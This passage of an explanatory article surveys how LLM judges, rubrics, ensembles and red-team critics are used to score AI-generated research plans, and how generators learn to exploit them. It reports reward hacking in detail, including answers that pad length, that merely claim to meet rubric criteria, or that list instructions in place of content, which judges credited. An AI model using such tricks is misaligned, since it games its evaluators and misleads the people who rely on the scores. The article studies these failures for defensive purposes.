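| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Names a control group and explains how to match it to the treated group | A control group, but no matching procedure |
| Treating something implicit as explicit | 34.6% | States which result would refute the hypothesis | A significance test, from which the judge infers the refuting result |
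| Matching the topic instead of the exact requirement | 29.4% | Corrects the significance threshold for testing 20 outcomes | A promise to use rigorous statistics |

The proportions barely changed over training or between subjects. They were nearly the same for both judges, although the weak one made about seven times as many errors. A stronger training judge therefore needs the same precautions. Instructions alone may not be enough, because the grading prompt already told judges to deny credit if any part of a criterion was missing. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones should prevent some partial credit. Requiring the judge to quote the passage that meets a criterion should make it harder to credit something the plan never states. The study tested neither change.

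### What a shared rubric hides

The panel used the same rubrics as the training judges, so its scores could show that a training judge had misapplied a criterion, but not that the rubric lacked one. If a rubric has no penalty for padding, even a judge that applies it perfectly won't mark a padded plan down.

To look for such omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare answers from the generator before and after training, both with and without the rubric. They used the medical run with the strong training judge. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the untrained base model on 78.4%. The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

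| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The researchers suggest that the rubrics gave too much weight to what answers included. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 questions. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a warning or a style feature, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require answers to avoid errors or other faults carried 8.6%. During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the share of absence-based criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

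When answers to the same question met more presence-based criteria, they also tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20). Meeting more of these criteria had almost no correlation with the proportion of claims that were wrong, so longer answers seem to contain more mistakes mainly because they make more claims. These are correlations, and the researchers did not test the explanation by retraining the generator on rebalanced rubrics. On HealthBench questions, whose rubrics give absence-based criteria 22.5% of the weight, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. That fits the explanation, but the questions also differ, so the rubrics may not be the reason the drop was small.

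The comparison without the rubric also used criteria. Judges were asked to rate conciseness and relevance, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. These instructions directly penalised the habits that the rubrics encouraged, so more neutral ones might have produced a smaller reversal. The fall in factual correctness is harder to dismiss, because users would want correct answers whatever the judges were told.

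The fall in the overall win rate during PaperGym's second training stage was a milder case of the same problem, in research plans.

A developer therefore needs two kinds of held-out judge, one with the rubric and one without. If the held-out rubric judge rejects credits that the training judge gives, the training judge is at fault. If the two agree but the judge without the rubric rates the plans as getting worse, the rubric probably omits something. A stronger training judge can reduce the decline in the second case, but not prevent it. In the medical runs, the overall rating from GPT-5.4 still fell by 0.95 points with the stronger training judge, compared with 2.26 points with the weaker one.

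### A check that needs no outside judge

Because running three frontier models at every check is expensive, Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper measure, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the generator and the rubric. It relies on the fact that a generator can often follow a rubric it can read. Even before training, the panel scored the generator's medical answers at 0.75 with the rubric in the prompt and 0.25 without it.

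To compute the gap, the developer puts the rubric in the prompt and samples ten answers to each test question. The developer then calculates how probable each answer is for the same generator with and without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

If the average log-probability per token is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3, and a typical token is e^−0.3, or 74%, as probable without the rubric as with it. With its sign reversed, the gap estimates the KL divergence per token between the generator's answers with and without the rubric. As the generator learns to meet the criteria unprompted, the gap moves towards zero. If training starts teaching it to exploit the judge, its answers without the rubric move in another direction, and the gap stops closing or widens again.

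The gap followed the panel's score closely, with within-run correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 across the four runs. Any two measures that rise early in training will correlate somewhat, so the timing of their peaks is a stricter test. The gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score in every run. With the weak judge, the training score did not reveal this peak, because it kept rising until the end of training or close to it.

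But the gap misses whatever the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the last checkpoint, even though the judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model to that checkpoint. The gap can therefore replace some of the panel's checks, but not the comparison without a rubric. Measuring it also requires access to the generator's token probabilities, which developers who use a model through a commercial service may not have.

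### How reuse wears out a held-out judge

Developers often use a held-out judge to choose among checkpoints, the copies of the generator saved during training. They may then report the winner's score from the same judge. That score tends to be too high because of the optimizer's curse, even though the judge's scores were never used as a training reward.

Suppose 30 checkpoints all have a true average score of 60, and each measured score has an independent standard error of one point. The highest of 30 independent normal draws is on average 2.04 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will score about 62 through luck alone. The inflation would be about one point with four checkpoints and 1.8 with sixteen.

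If scores vary between goals with a standard deviation of 20 points, a standard error of one point requires 400 goals. With 100 goals, the standard error doubles to two points and the inflation doubles to about four.

These figures assume that the errors are independent. If all 30 checkpoints write plans for the same goals, an unusually easy set of goals raises every score together and gives no checkpoint an advantage. If this shared error makes up half of the variance, the remaining error has a standard deviation of 0.71, and the inflation falls from 2.0 to 1.4 points. *Winning by Peeking* (2026), a study of automated machine learning, found only a small effect across 58 classification datasets. Choosing a model by its test score instead of with separate data made it look 0.11 percentage points better with two candidates and 0.27 points better with 80.

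Small test sets can produce far larger errors. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical problems in reinforcement learning, the developers chose checkpoints using 36 questions. When they rescored the apparent peaks on 500 questions, the scores dropped 7 to 11 points. Hu and Tang found similar inflation in GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a model's instructions and keeps the version with the best validation score. With 16 validation questions, the measured gain on one task was 18.8 points, while the real gain was 1.2 points.

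Testing checkpoints on more goals reduces the role of luck in choosing between them, but it does not correct the held-out judge's biases. If the judge overrates plans with long sections on risk, the checkpoint that writes the longest ones has an advantage, and testing on more goals makes that advantage more reliable. A single choice among 30 checkpoints exploits this bias only a little, so the held-out judge becomes unreliable much more slowly than a training judge does. But a developer who also uses the held-out judge to set the learning rate, edit the rubric and choose between training runs makes many such choices, and their effects add up.

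The developer can avoid this by saving a second judge for the final report. The developer chooses a checkpoint with the first held-out judge, fixes that choice, and then has the second judge score it on goals that weren't used in the selection. In the example of 30 equal checkpoints, the expected score is 60 again, provided the second judge is unbiased. Using new goals keeps the luck that helped a checkpoint get selected out of its final score, and a judge from another model family is less likely to share the first judge's biases. If the developer tries the runner-up after a disappointing result, the second judge becomes part of the selection too.

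The second judge should also score the starting model, so that the developer can report a gain. Hu and Tang tested this kind of before-and-after comparison using questions with known answers. Scoring the original and final instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias from the reported gain and reduced the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. That error is still as large as many real gains, so a final report may need several hundred goals.

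A final test on separate data may show that selecting a checkpoint achieved little. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, chose among 10 to 31 checkpoints of models trained on worked examples and tested the winners on separate questions. In mathematics, choosing by accuracy on about 300 validation examples beat keeping the last checkpoint by 0.01 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.33 to 0.35. Selection matters more when a generator trains on a judge's scores, because the last checkpoint may be well past the peak, as it was in the Scale AI runs with the weak judge. A stopping rule set before training would limit how many choices depend on the held-out judge.

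## Ensembles that penalise disagreement

A held-out judge can reveal exploitation but doesn't make it less rewarding. An ensemble is meant to reduce the reward by basing the proxy score on several judges. A trick that fools only one judge then raises the score less, because the other judges' scores count too, but a trick that fools every judge raises it as much as before.

### Three ways to combine scores

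Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules. The mean is the plain average of the judges' scores, and the minimum is the lowest of them. The third rule subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

penalised score = mean − λ × variance

The variance is the average squared distance between the judges' scores and their mean. The developer chooses λ, the weight of the penalty.

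Suppose three judges score three plans out of 10. Plan A needs data that its own survey would not collect, and only the third judge notices. Plan B is sound but modest. Plan C relies on a measurement that no existing instrument can make, and all three judges miss this. With λ set to 0.5, the rules give:

| Plan | Judges' scores | Mean | Minimum | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 9, 3 | 7.00 | 3.0 | 3.00 |
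| B | 7, 6.5, 7 | 6.83 | 6.5 | 6.81 |
| C | 9, 9, 9 | 9.00 | 9.0 | 9.00 |

Under the mean, A beats B because its two high scores outweigh the low one. Under the other two rules, B beats A by a wide margin. C wins under all three because it has no low score and no variance to subtract.

The rules also differ in how much a generator gains by fooling one judge. Suppose all three judges score a plan at 6, and the generator then finds a phrase that adds 3 points to one judge's score. The mean rises to 7 and the minimum stays at 6. The penalised score also stays at 6, because the variance is now 2 and subtracting half of it cancels the rise in the mean. A smaller increase does raise the penalised score, because variance grows with the square of the gap. Adding 1.5 points to one judge's score raises the mean to 6.5 and the variance to 0.5, so the penalised score rises to 6.25.

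The minimum blocks both tricks. It works as long as at least one judge does not overrate the plan, but it also lets one erratic judge give a good plan a low score. If one judge marks everything two points lower than the others, the minimum is that judge's score and the other judges have no effect. Developers therefore need to put the judges on a common scale first. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, do this by subtracting each judge's average score and dividing by the spread of its scores, using data kept separate from the search and the final evaluation.

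The right λ also depends on the scale of the scores. With scores out of 10, any λ above about 0.02 puts B ahead of A. If the same scores run from 0 to 1, λ has to exceed 0.21, because dividing the scores by 10 divides their variance by 100. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) subtracts the standard deviation instead, which avoids the problem because the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to the scores.

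### The first experiments, in 2023

Coste and colleagues used a synthetic setup like that of Gao and colleagues, with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters and proxy models that mostly had 44 million. The models scored answers to general instructions. In one version, the researchers flipped 25% of the proxy models' training labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. Each ensemble had five members trained on the same data. The members differed only in their random seed, which determined the order of the data and the starting weights of the layer that produces the score.

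The researchers tested best-of-*n* with up to 12,500 candidates. Compared with the average single reward model, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% when the labels were clean and up to about 75% when they were noisy. The researchers found no over-optimisation when they used the minimum or the penalised score, but they found some when they used the mean with noisy labels.

Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Taking the ensemble's minimum score or penalising disagreement reduced it, but the researchers also had to add a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, to prevent it. With noisy labels, a single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably.

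Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google, reached a more cautious conclusion in the same year. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed between copies. They fine-tuned each copy five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were to summarise Reddit posts, to answer as a helpful assistant, and to write news summaries faithful to the article.

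On ordinary test data the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, for example, they averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet on the first two tasks, two models with different pretraining chose different winners from the same 16 candidates more than half the time. During reinforcement learning on the Reddit task, the models' rankings disagreed more as the generator's output moved away from the text the models had learned from.

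This suggested building ensembles from models with different pretraining. These ensembles did better than ones whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both kinds did better than single reward models. This makes sense, because when a judge picked a winner, models that shared its pretraining tended to overrate that winner too. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that taking the ensemble's minimum score worked worse overall than taking the mean, the median or the mean minus the standard deviation.

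But some errors remained in every ensemble. Generators trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote too much, and assistants relied on formulaic layouts. One long reply, the counterpart of plan C, got a high score from all the reward models even though it did not answer the user.

The source of the labels probably explains why Coste and colleagues found so much less of this. More varied members can't be the reason, since their ensembles differed only in fine-tuning, the weaker of the two kinds of variation. Randomly flipped labels favour no particular style of answer, so they are unlikely to give every member the same bias. Human preferences can do that if raters tend to like, say, longer answers. The synthetic setup also cannot detect the gold model's own mistakes. If that model scores long answers too highly, the experiment counts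 length as quality. Eisenstein and colleagues used human-annotated data and examined what the generators wrote.

The two teams also differed in how much they optimised. Eisenstein and colleagues trained roughly to convergence at each strength of the KL penalty, whereas Coste and colleagues tracked scores over a fixed 3,000 steps. With best-of-*n*, however, Eisenstein and colleagues optimised less, comparing at most 64 candidates.

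All these models were tiny by today's standards, and none judged plans. A developer who now uses judges from several companies gets different pretraining and different training data without extra effort. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tested such a mixture on school mathematics problems. The reward was the average confidence of four models, from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, that a solution was correct. Accuracy rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising. This shows that varied pretraining is not enough. A penalty for disagreement might still have helped, since the ensemble used a plain mean and one of the four judges was the generator itself.

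### How many judges a panel is worth

The more two judges' errors coincide, the less the second one adds. Suppose that each of *k* judges has errors with variance σ², and that φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. The average of the panel's scores then has an error variance of σ² × (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)/*k*. For a panel of independent judges, the error variance would be σ² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

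effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

The effective number is *k* if φ is 0, and 1 for any *k* if φ is 1. For nine judges with φ = 0.391, the denominator is 1 + 8 × 0.391 = 4.128, and the effective number is 9/4.128, or 2.18. Adding judges with the same correlation cannot raise it above 1/φ, which is 2.56.

The effect on selection follows from the earlier example of choosing the best of 100 plans, in which a single judge's error varies as much as true quality does. Here the proxy score is the panel's mean:

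| Panel | Effective number | Winner's expected quality | Inflation | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 judge | 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 71% |
| 9 judges, φ = 0.391 | 2.18 | 2.08 | 0.95 | 83% |
| Unlimited judges, φ = 0.391 | 2.56 | 2.13 | 0.83 | 85% |
| 9 independent judges | 9 | 2.38 | 0.26 | 95% |

Nine correlated judges therefore still help, but they leave more than three times as much inflation as nine independent ones. The calculation also underestimates the inflation from a generator that can produce the shared error systematically, because it treats that error as random.

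The correlation of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven families in May 2026. The task was to classify whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for its best member, Qwen3-32B. A majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

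All nine judges agreed on 319 items, and they were right on 90.9% of those, so a unanimous verdict was wrong once in 11 cases. If nine judges of this quality made independent errors, a unanimous verdict would be wrong only about once in 5,000 cases.

Part of the correlation may come from the labels. Afrin and Shihab prove that independent noise in the gold score looks exactly like an error shared by all the judges, since a wrong gold score makes every judge seem wrong at once. Ambiguous items can have a similar effect. But Kohli estimated that ten human labels on the same items were worth 5.8 independent votes, so ambiguity cannot explain all of the correlation.

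The obvious remedies did little to help. Rewording the prompt left the effective number almost unchanged. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94, and using only one judge per family lowered it to 1.93. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies, so the three-company panel that Mahmoud and colleagues used as their reference may be less independent than it looks.

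### The case for panels

Verga and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, found that panels of smaller, varied models outperformed single large judges across six datasets. According to Kohli, they compared the panels with the average individual judge, so the two results are compatible. Kohli's own panel also beat the average of its nine judges, 67.5%, by 4.5 points, while barely matching the best one. A developer needs trusted labels to identify the best judge, and these are scarce for plans. Without them, a panel is a sensible protection against picking a poor judge.

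More capable judges don't necessarily make better panels. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (September 2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim measured the errors judges made when choosing the better of two answers. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompt styles each. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which made the panel equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. They also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs from RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences. These three models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges.

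Adding judges that make different errors helps a panel only if those judges are accurate enough. The errors of frontier and open models were only weakly correlated, at 0.07 on average, and a mixed panel of eleven was equivalent to 3.83 independent judges. But its majority vote was right on 91.5% of the RewardBench pairs, against 93.3% for the three frontier models alone, because the weaker judges cast many wrong votes. On PKU-SafeRLHF, where the frontier models had little advantage, the mixed panel was right more often than the frontier models alone, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

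Correlated votes also distort comparisons between generators. If ten judges each compare the same 100 pairs of answers, treating their 1,000 votes as independent observations overstates the evidence. On one part of RewardBench, Hossain and colleagues found a significant difference in 79% of such samples when they counted every vote separately, but in only 52% when they counted each pair once. A developer comparing two plan generators should therefore combine the panel's votes on each goal before testing for a significant difference.

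However, the average correlation alone may not show how reliable an ensemble is. Hossain and colleagues show that when errors are concentrated in one vulnerable group of judges, this average can fall while majority decisions become less reliable.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, another paper from September, found that a panel's size in human terms depends on what one wants from it. They gave 32 models three language-inference tasks with 100 human labels per item:

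| Question | Answer for 32 judges |
|---|---|
| How many independent right-or-wrong votes is the panel worth? | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| How many people would match the spread of human opinion equally well? | 2.3 to 3.75 |
| How many people would show equally varied errors? | 4.2 to 6.5 |

The last figure makes the judges look best but is the least useful for scoring, because judges can err in many different ways and still be far from human opinion on average. Li and colleagues project that another 32 judges would add the equivalent of about a tenth of a person by the second measure.

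Choosing judges carefully helped more than adding more of them. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two with less accurate ones whose errors overlapped less. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and the variety of errors rose by 25% to 56%. Luck may account for some of the accuracy gains, because they are small and even the five-judge search covered 3,645 candidate panels.

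These studies had judges vote on fixed items. Afrin and Shihab studied selection, where searching for the highest score also tends to find the panel's mistakes. They prove that, apart from any constant bias for the prompt, the winner's score exceeds its true quality by at most √(2*v* log *K*) on average, where *K* is the number of candidates and *v* reflects the variance of the panel's average error. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 multiplies this limit by only 1.41. But the proof assumes that very large errors are rare and stay rare as the search proceeds, an assumption that a generator trained against the panel can easily violate.

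The experiment used school mathematics problems and a very small generator that was correct on only 3% of its attempts. For 44 of 120 test problems, at least one of 32 candidate answers was correct. The best single judge selected a correct answer for 9 problems, the mean of five judges for 12, and the minimum and the penalised score for 13 each. Five judges beat one by an average of 2.8 percentage points across every possible choice of the single judge, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. The penalised score's one-problem lead over the mean is not evidence that it works better.

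### Aggregated ratings of business strategies

Some of the evidence most relevant to plans comes from business. In *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025) compared language models with human experts on two sets of 60 business models, descriptions of how a company would make money. An AI wrote one set, and the other came from entries to a competition. The language models compared pairs of business models from the same industry and predicted which was more likely to succeed. The researchers varied the language model, the prompt and the model's assigned role, such as founder or investor.

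Single verdicts were unreliable. *The Promise and Pitfalls of AI in Strategic Decision-Making*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the study, reports how often a model gave the same answer after the researchers swapped the order of the two options. The figure ranged from 29.9% for GPT-3.5 on the competition entries to 80.9% for GPT-4 Turbo on the AI-written set. Both results came from a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The combined verdicts were much better and correlated at about 0.67 with the experts' ratings in both sets. They matched the experts' top choice in five of ten industries in the first set and four of ten in the second. If each industry had six business models, random guessing would match the experts' choice in one or two industries.

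Combining more verdicts helped more than varying the models, roles and prompts. This seems to conflict with Yang, Hou and Yang, who found that asking the same judge repeatedly is nearly useless. On a set of deliberately difficult comparisons, the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, because its errors on repeated runs were almost identical. The results probably differ because of what the judges were asked for the extra verdicts. A judge that favours whichever option comes first will repeat that mistake if the question stays the same, but changing the order cancels it out.

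McCombs School of Business' *Need a Business Plan?* describes a similar result for complete business plans. Harsh Ketkar and other researchers had GPT assess each competition entry three times. GPT's scores correlated more strongly with the investors' average than the investors' scores did with one another. That comparison favours GPT, since an average of several investors' scores is less noisy than any one investor's score and so easier to match.

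These results are encouraging for a developer who needs to sort existing strategies. They are weaker evidence about training, because nobody had optimised the business models against the judges that rated them. Agreement was 0.67 on ordinary plans, but it could be much lower on plans from a generator trained against the panel.

### Disagreement as a penalty and as a reason for review

A penalty takes little compute and applies to every plan, so a developer can use it at each step of training. But it lowers the score of any plan that divides the judges, whoever is right. Plan A deserved its penalty because the third judge had found a real flaw. If that judge had merely disliked an unfamiliar method, the penalty would have lowered the score of a good plan. Honest disagreement is common in this field. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, a study with about 3,000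 expert scores for 300 product ideas, the experts often disagreed. A generator trained with a penalty may learn to avoid whatever provokes disagreement, including bold ideas.

A developer can instead leave the score unchanged and send disputed plans to a human reviewer, who can reject plan A if the objection holds and keep it if not. In Kohli's results, the nine judges disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 items, and the majority was right on 63.1% of those, so about 251 of the panel's 280 errors were on disputed items. Reviewing every disputed item would have found about 90% of the errors, but would have meant checking 68% of the items. Each review of a plan takes an expert's time, so a developer would have to reserve review for the widest disagreements or for plans close to acceptance.

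Disagreement is sometimes a poor guide. Afrin and Shihab cite work by Gleave and Irving (2022), who used an ensemble of reward models to choose which examples people should label next. Choosing the examples on which the ensemble disagreed most worked no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they shared a pretrained model.

Agreement does not show that a plan is good. Plan C would score 9, 9 and 9 if it deserved a 9 and the judges made no error, or if it deserved a 4 and every judge overrated it by 5 points. Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores alone are not enough to distinguish these cases without further assumptions, because an error common to all judges cancels out of every difference between their scores. Optimisation makes the second case more likely, since the penalty removes plans that only some judges overrate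 and leaves those that all of them overrate. Human reviewers therefore need to see some plans on which the judges agree, because they would never see plan C if they were sent only disputed plans.

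## Red-teaming the top-ranked plans

Red-teaming is a way to find plans like C, which every judge overrates. The developer gives the top-ranked plans to a critic (a model or a person) whose only task is to find out why each plan would fail.

Thorough criticism takes far more work than scoring, because the critic may have to search the literature, redo calculations and respond to rebuttals, so it is best reserved for the shortlist. Those are the plans the developer will act on, and choosing the highest scores also tends to pick out plans the judge overrated. However, red-teaming only the shortlist misses good plans that the judge ranked too low.

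### The procedure, applied to one plan

Suppose a group of clinics wants to know whether text-message reminders raise attendance at follow-up appointments. A generator writes 100 plans for a trial, and a judge scores them on ten equally weighted criteria. The leading plan scores 0.9 and the runner-up 0.7. The leading plan would send reminders at four clinics and not at four others, with 500 patients per clinic. By its calculation, 4,000 patients give a 94% chance of detecting a rise in attendance from 70% to 75%.

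The developer first freezes the shortlist by saving each plan's text and score, along with a rule for what happens if an objection succeeds. Otherwise the generator could revise a plan during the review, or the developer could judge a favourite more leniently.

The critic should be a model that did not score the plans, because the judge would probably miss the same flaws again. The critic receives the goal and the plan but not the scores or the judge's verdicts. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, show how much such information can distort a check. They asked four models whether answers cited technical standards that newer ones had replaced. Given only both documents, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 outdated citations. When the researchers added a line from an incomplete record that wrongly listed the old document as in force, it caught one. Even the least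 affected model, Claude Opus 4.5, dropped from 17 to 9. Warning the models that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for three of them but also brought back false alarms. A verdict of "met" from the judge could mislead a critic in the same way, so withholding the verdict is safer than adding a warning.

The developer asks the critic to find a fatal flaw, one that would stop the trial from answering its question even if the staff followed the plan exactly. The judge failures that Mahmoud and colleagues catalogued, such as crediting half of a compound criterion, make a useful checklist. Each objection must cite a passage in the plan or a fact that someone can check. Another model, the defender, may answer using only the frozen text, so it cannot repair a flaw while denying that it exists. A referee that took no part in the scoring, criticism or defence then rules on each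 objection.

| Objection | Evidence cited | Defender's answer | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trial is far too small because it assigns whole clinics, not individual patients | The sample-size passage and the standard formula for such trials | The analysis allows for differences between clinics | Upheld |
| Patients never consent to the messages | The recruitment section, which doesn't mention consent | The ethics section describes how patients can opt out beforehand, with the ethics board's approval | Overruled |
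| Patients may find the messages annoying | None | None needed | Discarded |

The upheld objection is that patients at the same clinic tend to resemble one another, perhaps because they live in the same area or deal with the same receptionist. The formula for the effective number of judges applies to patients too. If the correlation between outcomes at the same clinic is 0.02, the 500 patients at one clinic are worth 500 / (1 + 499 × 0.02), or about 46 independent ones, and all 4,000 are worth about 364. The chance of detecting the rise in attendance therefore falls from 94% to about 19%. The defender is right that the analysis allows for differences between clinics, but this only corrects the estimate of uncertainty and doesn't make the rise easier to detect.

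The referee can make mistakes like any other judge, and a fluent argument may make a weak point sound strong. Requiring evidence limits this risk, but a developer about to spend a lot of money on a plan should have an expert check the ruling.

How the developer rescores the plan matters as much as the ruling. The rubric probably has a criterion about justifying the sample size, which the judge marked as met. Changing only that verdict lowers the plan's score from 0.9 to 0.8, which still beats the runner-up's 0.7, so the clinics would run a trial that is very likely to find nothing. A fatal flaw should therefore disqualify the plan whatever its score. For a lesser flaw, the developer need only withdraw credit for the criteria it affects. The developer can also ask the generator for a repaired version, perhaps one that assigns individual patients within each clinic, but that is a new plan and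 needs its own scoring and criticism.

Finally, the developer adds a criterion to the rubric that catches the confirmed flaw, such as requiring the sample-size calculation to account for clustering, the tendency of patients at the same clinic to resemble one another. The developer should then rescore all 100 plans, because others may share the flaw. If the rubric also supplies training rewards, the generator may learn to satisfy the new criterion by just mentioning clustering, so the criterion should require the corrected number. For the same reason, the developer should not routinely give the critic's objections to the generator as feedback.

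### Controls for a critic that always objects

A critic told to find a fatal flaw will often report one even when none exists. Suppose 20 of 100 plans have fatal flaws, and the critic objects to 90% of those plans and 30% of the sound ones. It then objects to 18 flawed plans and 24 sound ones, so most of its objections are wrong. A developer who sends the critic only the shortlist has no good way to estimate its false-alarm rate, which is 30% in this example.

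The remedy is to mix a control group of mid-ranked plans into the shortlist without telling the critic which are which. Suppose the critic claims to find fatal flaws in eight of ten shortlisted plans and in eight of ten mid-ranked plans. Experts then check all ten mid-ranked plans and find that seven are sound. If the critic objected to the three flawed plans and to five of the seven sound ones, its false-alarm rate is about 71%, and its objections to the shortlist are weak evidence that the generator has fooled the judge.

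The mid-ranked control plans also test the ranking. If the judge's scores track plan quality, the shortlisted plans should have fewer fatal flaws than the controls. If the referee upholds objections to the shortlisted plans at least as often as to the controls, the judge's preferences near the top are probably uninformative or favor flawed plans. Ten plans per group are too few to tell, since a difference between two and four upheld objections could easily be chance, so the developer would need to pool results from many goals.

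However, mid-ranked plans differ from shortlisted ones in many ways, and a more closely matched comparison gives a sharper test. For every answer citing a replaced document, Shah and colleagues wrote a second answer citing the same document, but for a question about a date before the replacement existed. The second answer is correct, so a model that objects to both is reacting to the document's age. In a pilot, this exposed an open model that flagged almost every old citation, whatever date the question concerned, and that would have looked excellent if judged only by the number of errors it caught.

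The equivalent for the clinic plan is a copy that differs only in assigning individual patients within each clinic. A critic that makes the same objection to this copy has recognised a familiar kind of trial without checking the design. Like Shah and colleagues, the developer should also count a flaw as caught only if the critic gives the right reason, so the critic in the example would get no credit for rejecting the plan over consent.

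### Objections that leave the score unchanged

Language models often point out a flaw in a piece of work and then score it as if the flaw weren't there. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that model reviewers of research papers frequently raised concerns about integrity but still gave scores high enough for acceptance. In two of the cases described in *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of how models grade students' mathematics, the judge identified the student's key error but still gave too many marks.

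*The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) measured this gap with planted flaws. For one type of flaw, a model auditing 23 research packages flagged the problem as critical in 22 cases, but the relevant score did not fall to the level the rubric prescribed. In 17 of the packages, the model also rounded its overall average up just enough to reach the threshold for acceptance. The researchers suggest that models should only list their findings and a fixed rule should compute the verdict from the list. The developer in the clinic example uses such a rule, deciding before the review that an upheld fatal flaw disqualifies a plan. If a model wrote the final score after reading the debate, it could accept the objection and still not lower the score.

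Regrading can also remove credit that a judge should not have given. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, studied answers to science questions rather than plans. They first trained a small model to imitate answers from a larger one, which was given the rubric and told to maximise the score. They then trained the small model on rewards from a judge, Qwen3-32B, and the small model increasingly wrote answers that claimed to be correct. When a question asked for a derivation in statistical physics, its answer claimed to present the derivation, to be at least 7,000 words long and to meet the rubric criteria. The judge gave it full marks. An answer from a differently trained model gave actual formulas and scored 0.648.

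By step 600, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2% of the answers. The researchers had the same judge regrade these. They told it to give an answer no credit just for claiming to be correct, and to quote supporting text for each content criterion it marked as met. They then removed credit wherever the quotation was missing, was only a heading or only asked for an answer.

| Stage | Average score of all 4,096 answers |
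|---|---|
| Original grading | 0.830 |
| After regrading by the same judge | 0.422 |
| After checking the quotations | 0.404 |

The unflagged answers kept their original scores, so the flagged ones lost 0.57 on average. The judge could evidently recognise missing content once the researchers told it what to look for, so a critic does not always need to be a stronger model. Most of the correction came from the new instructions, and checking the quotations added little.

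The search caught only phrases that the researchers already knew about. In another run, the larger model was not instructed to maximise the score, and the small model learned a different trick. It wrote instructions for an answer, such as "provide a quantitative example", and the judge gave credit as if the example were there. Regrading lowered the average score in that run from 0.677 to 0.362.

This second trick is harder to detect in plans, because plans consist of instructions anyway. The search rule for it flagged any answer with at least five bullet points beginning with words like "discuss" or "provide", which would also flag many sound plans. A critic has to ask whether someone could follow the instruction. For example, "correct for clustering" leaves the work undone unless the plan also states the assumed correlation and the resulting number of clinics.

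The regrading lacked a good control for false alarms. The average score of a comparison model, which had learned from the larger model's word-by-word predictions on its own answers, fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. But the phrase search had flagged just 1.7% of that model's answers, so the stricter judge reread very few of them. The small drop shows that the comparison model rarely used the trick, but it provides little evidence about how often the stricter instructions led the judge to deny good answers credit they deserved. Regrading a random sample of unflagged answers would have measured that.

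### Devil's advocates and premortems

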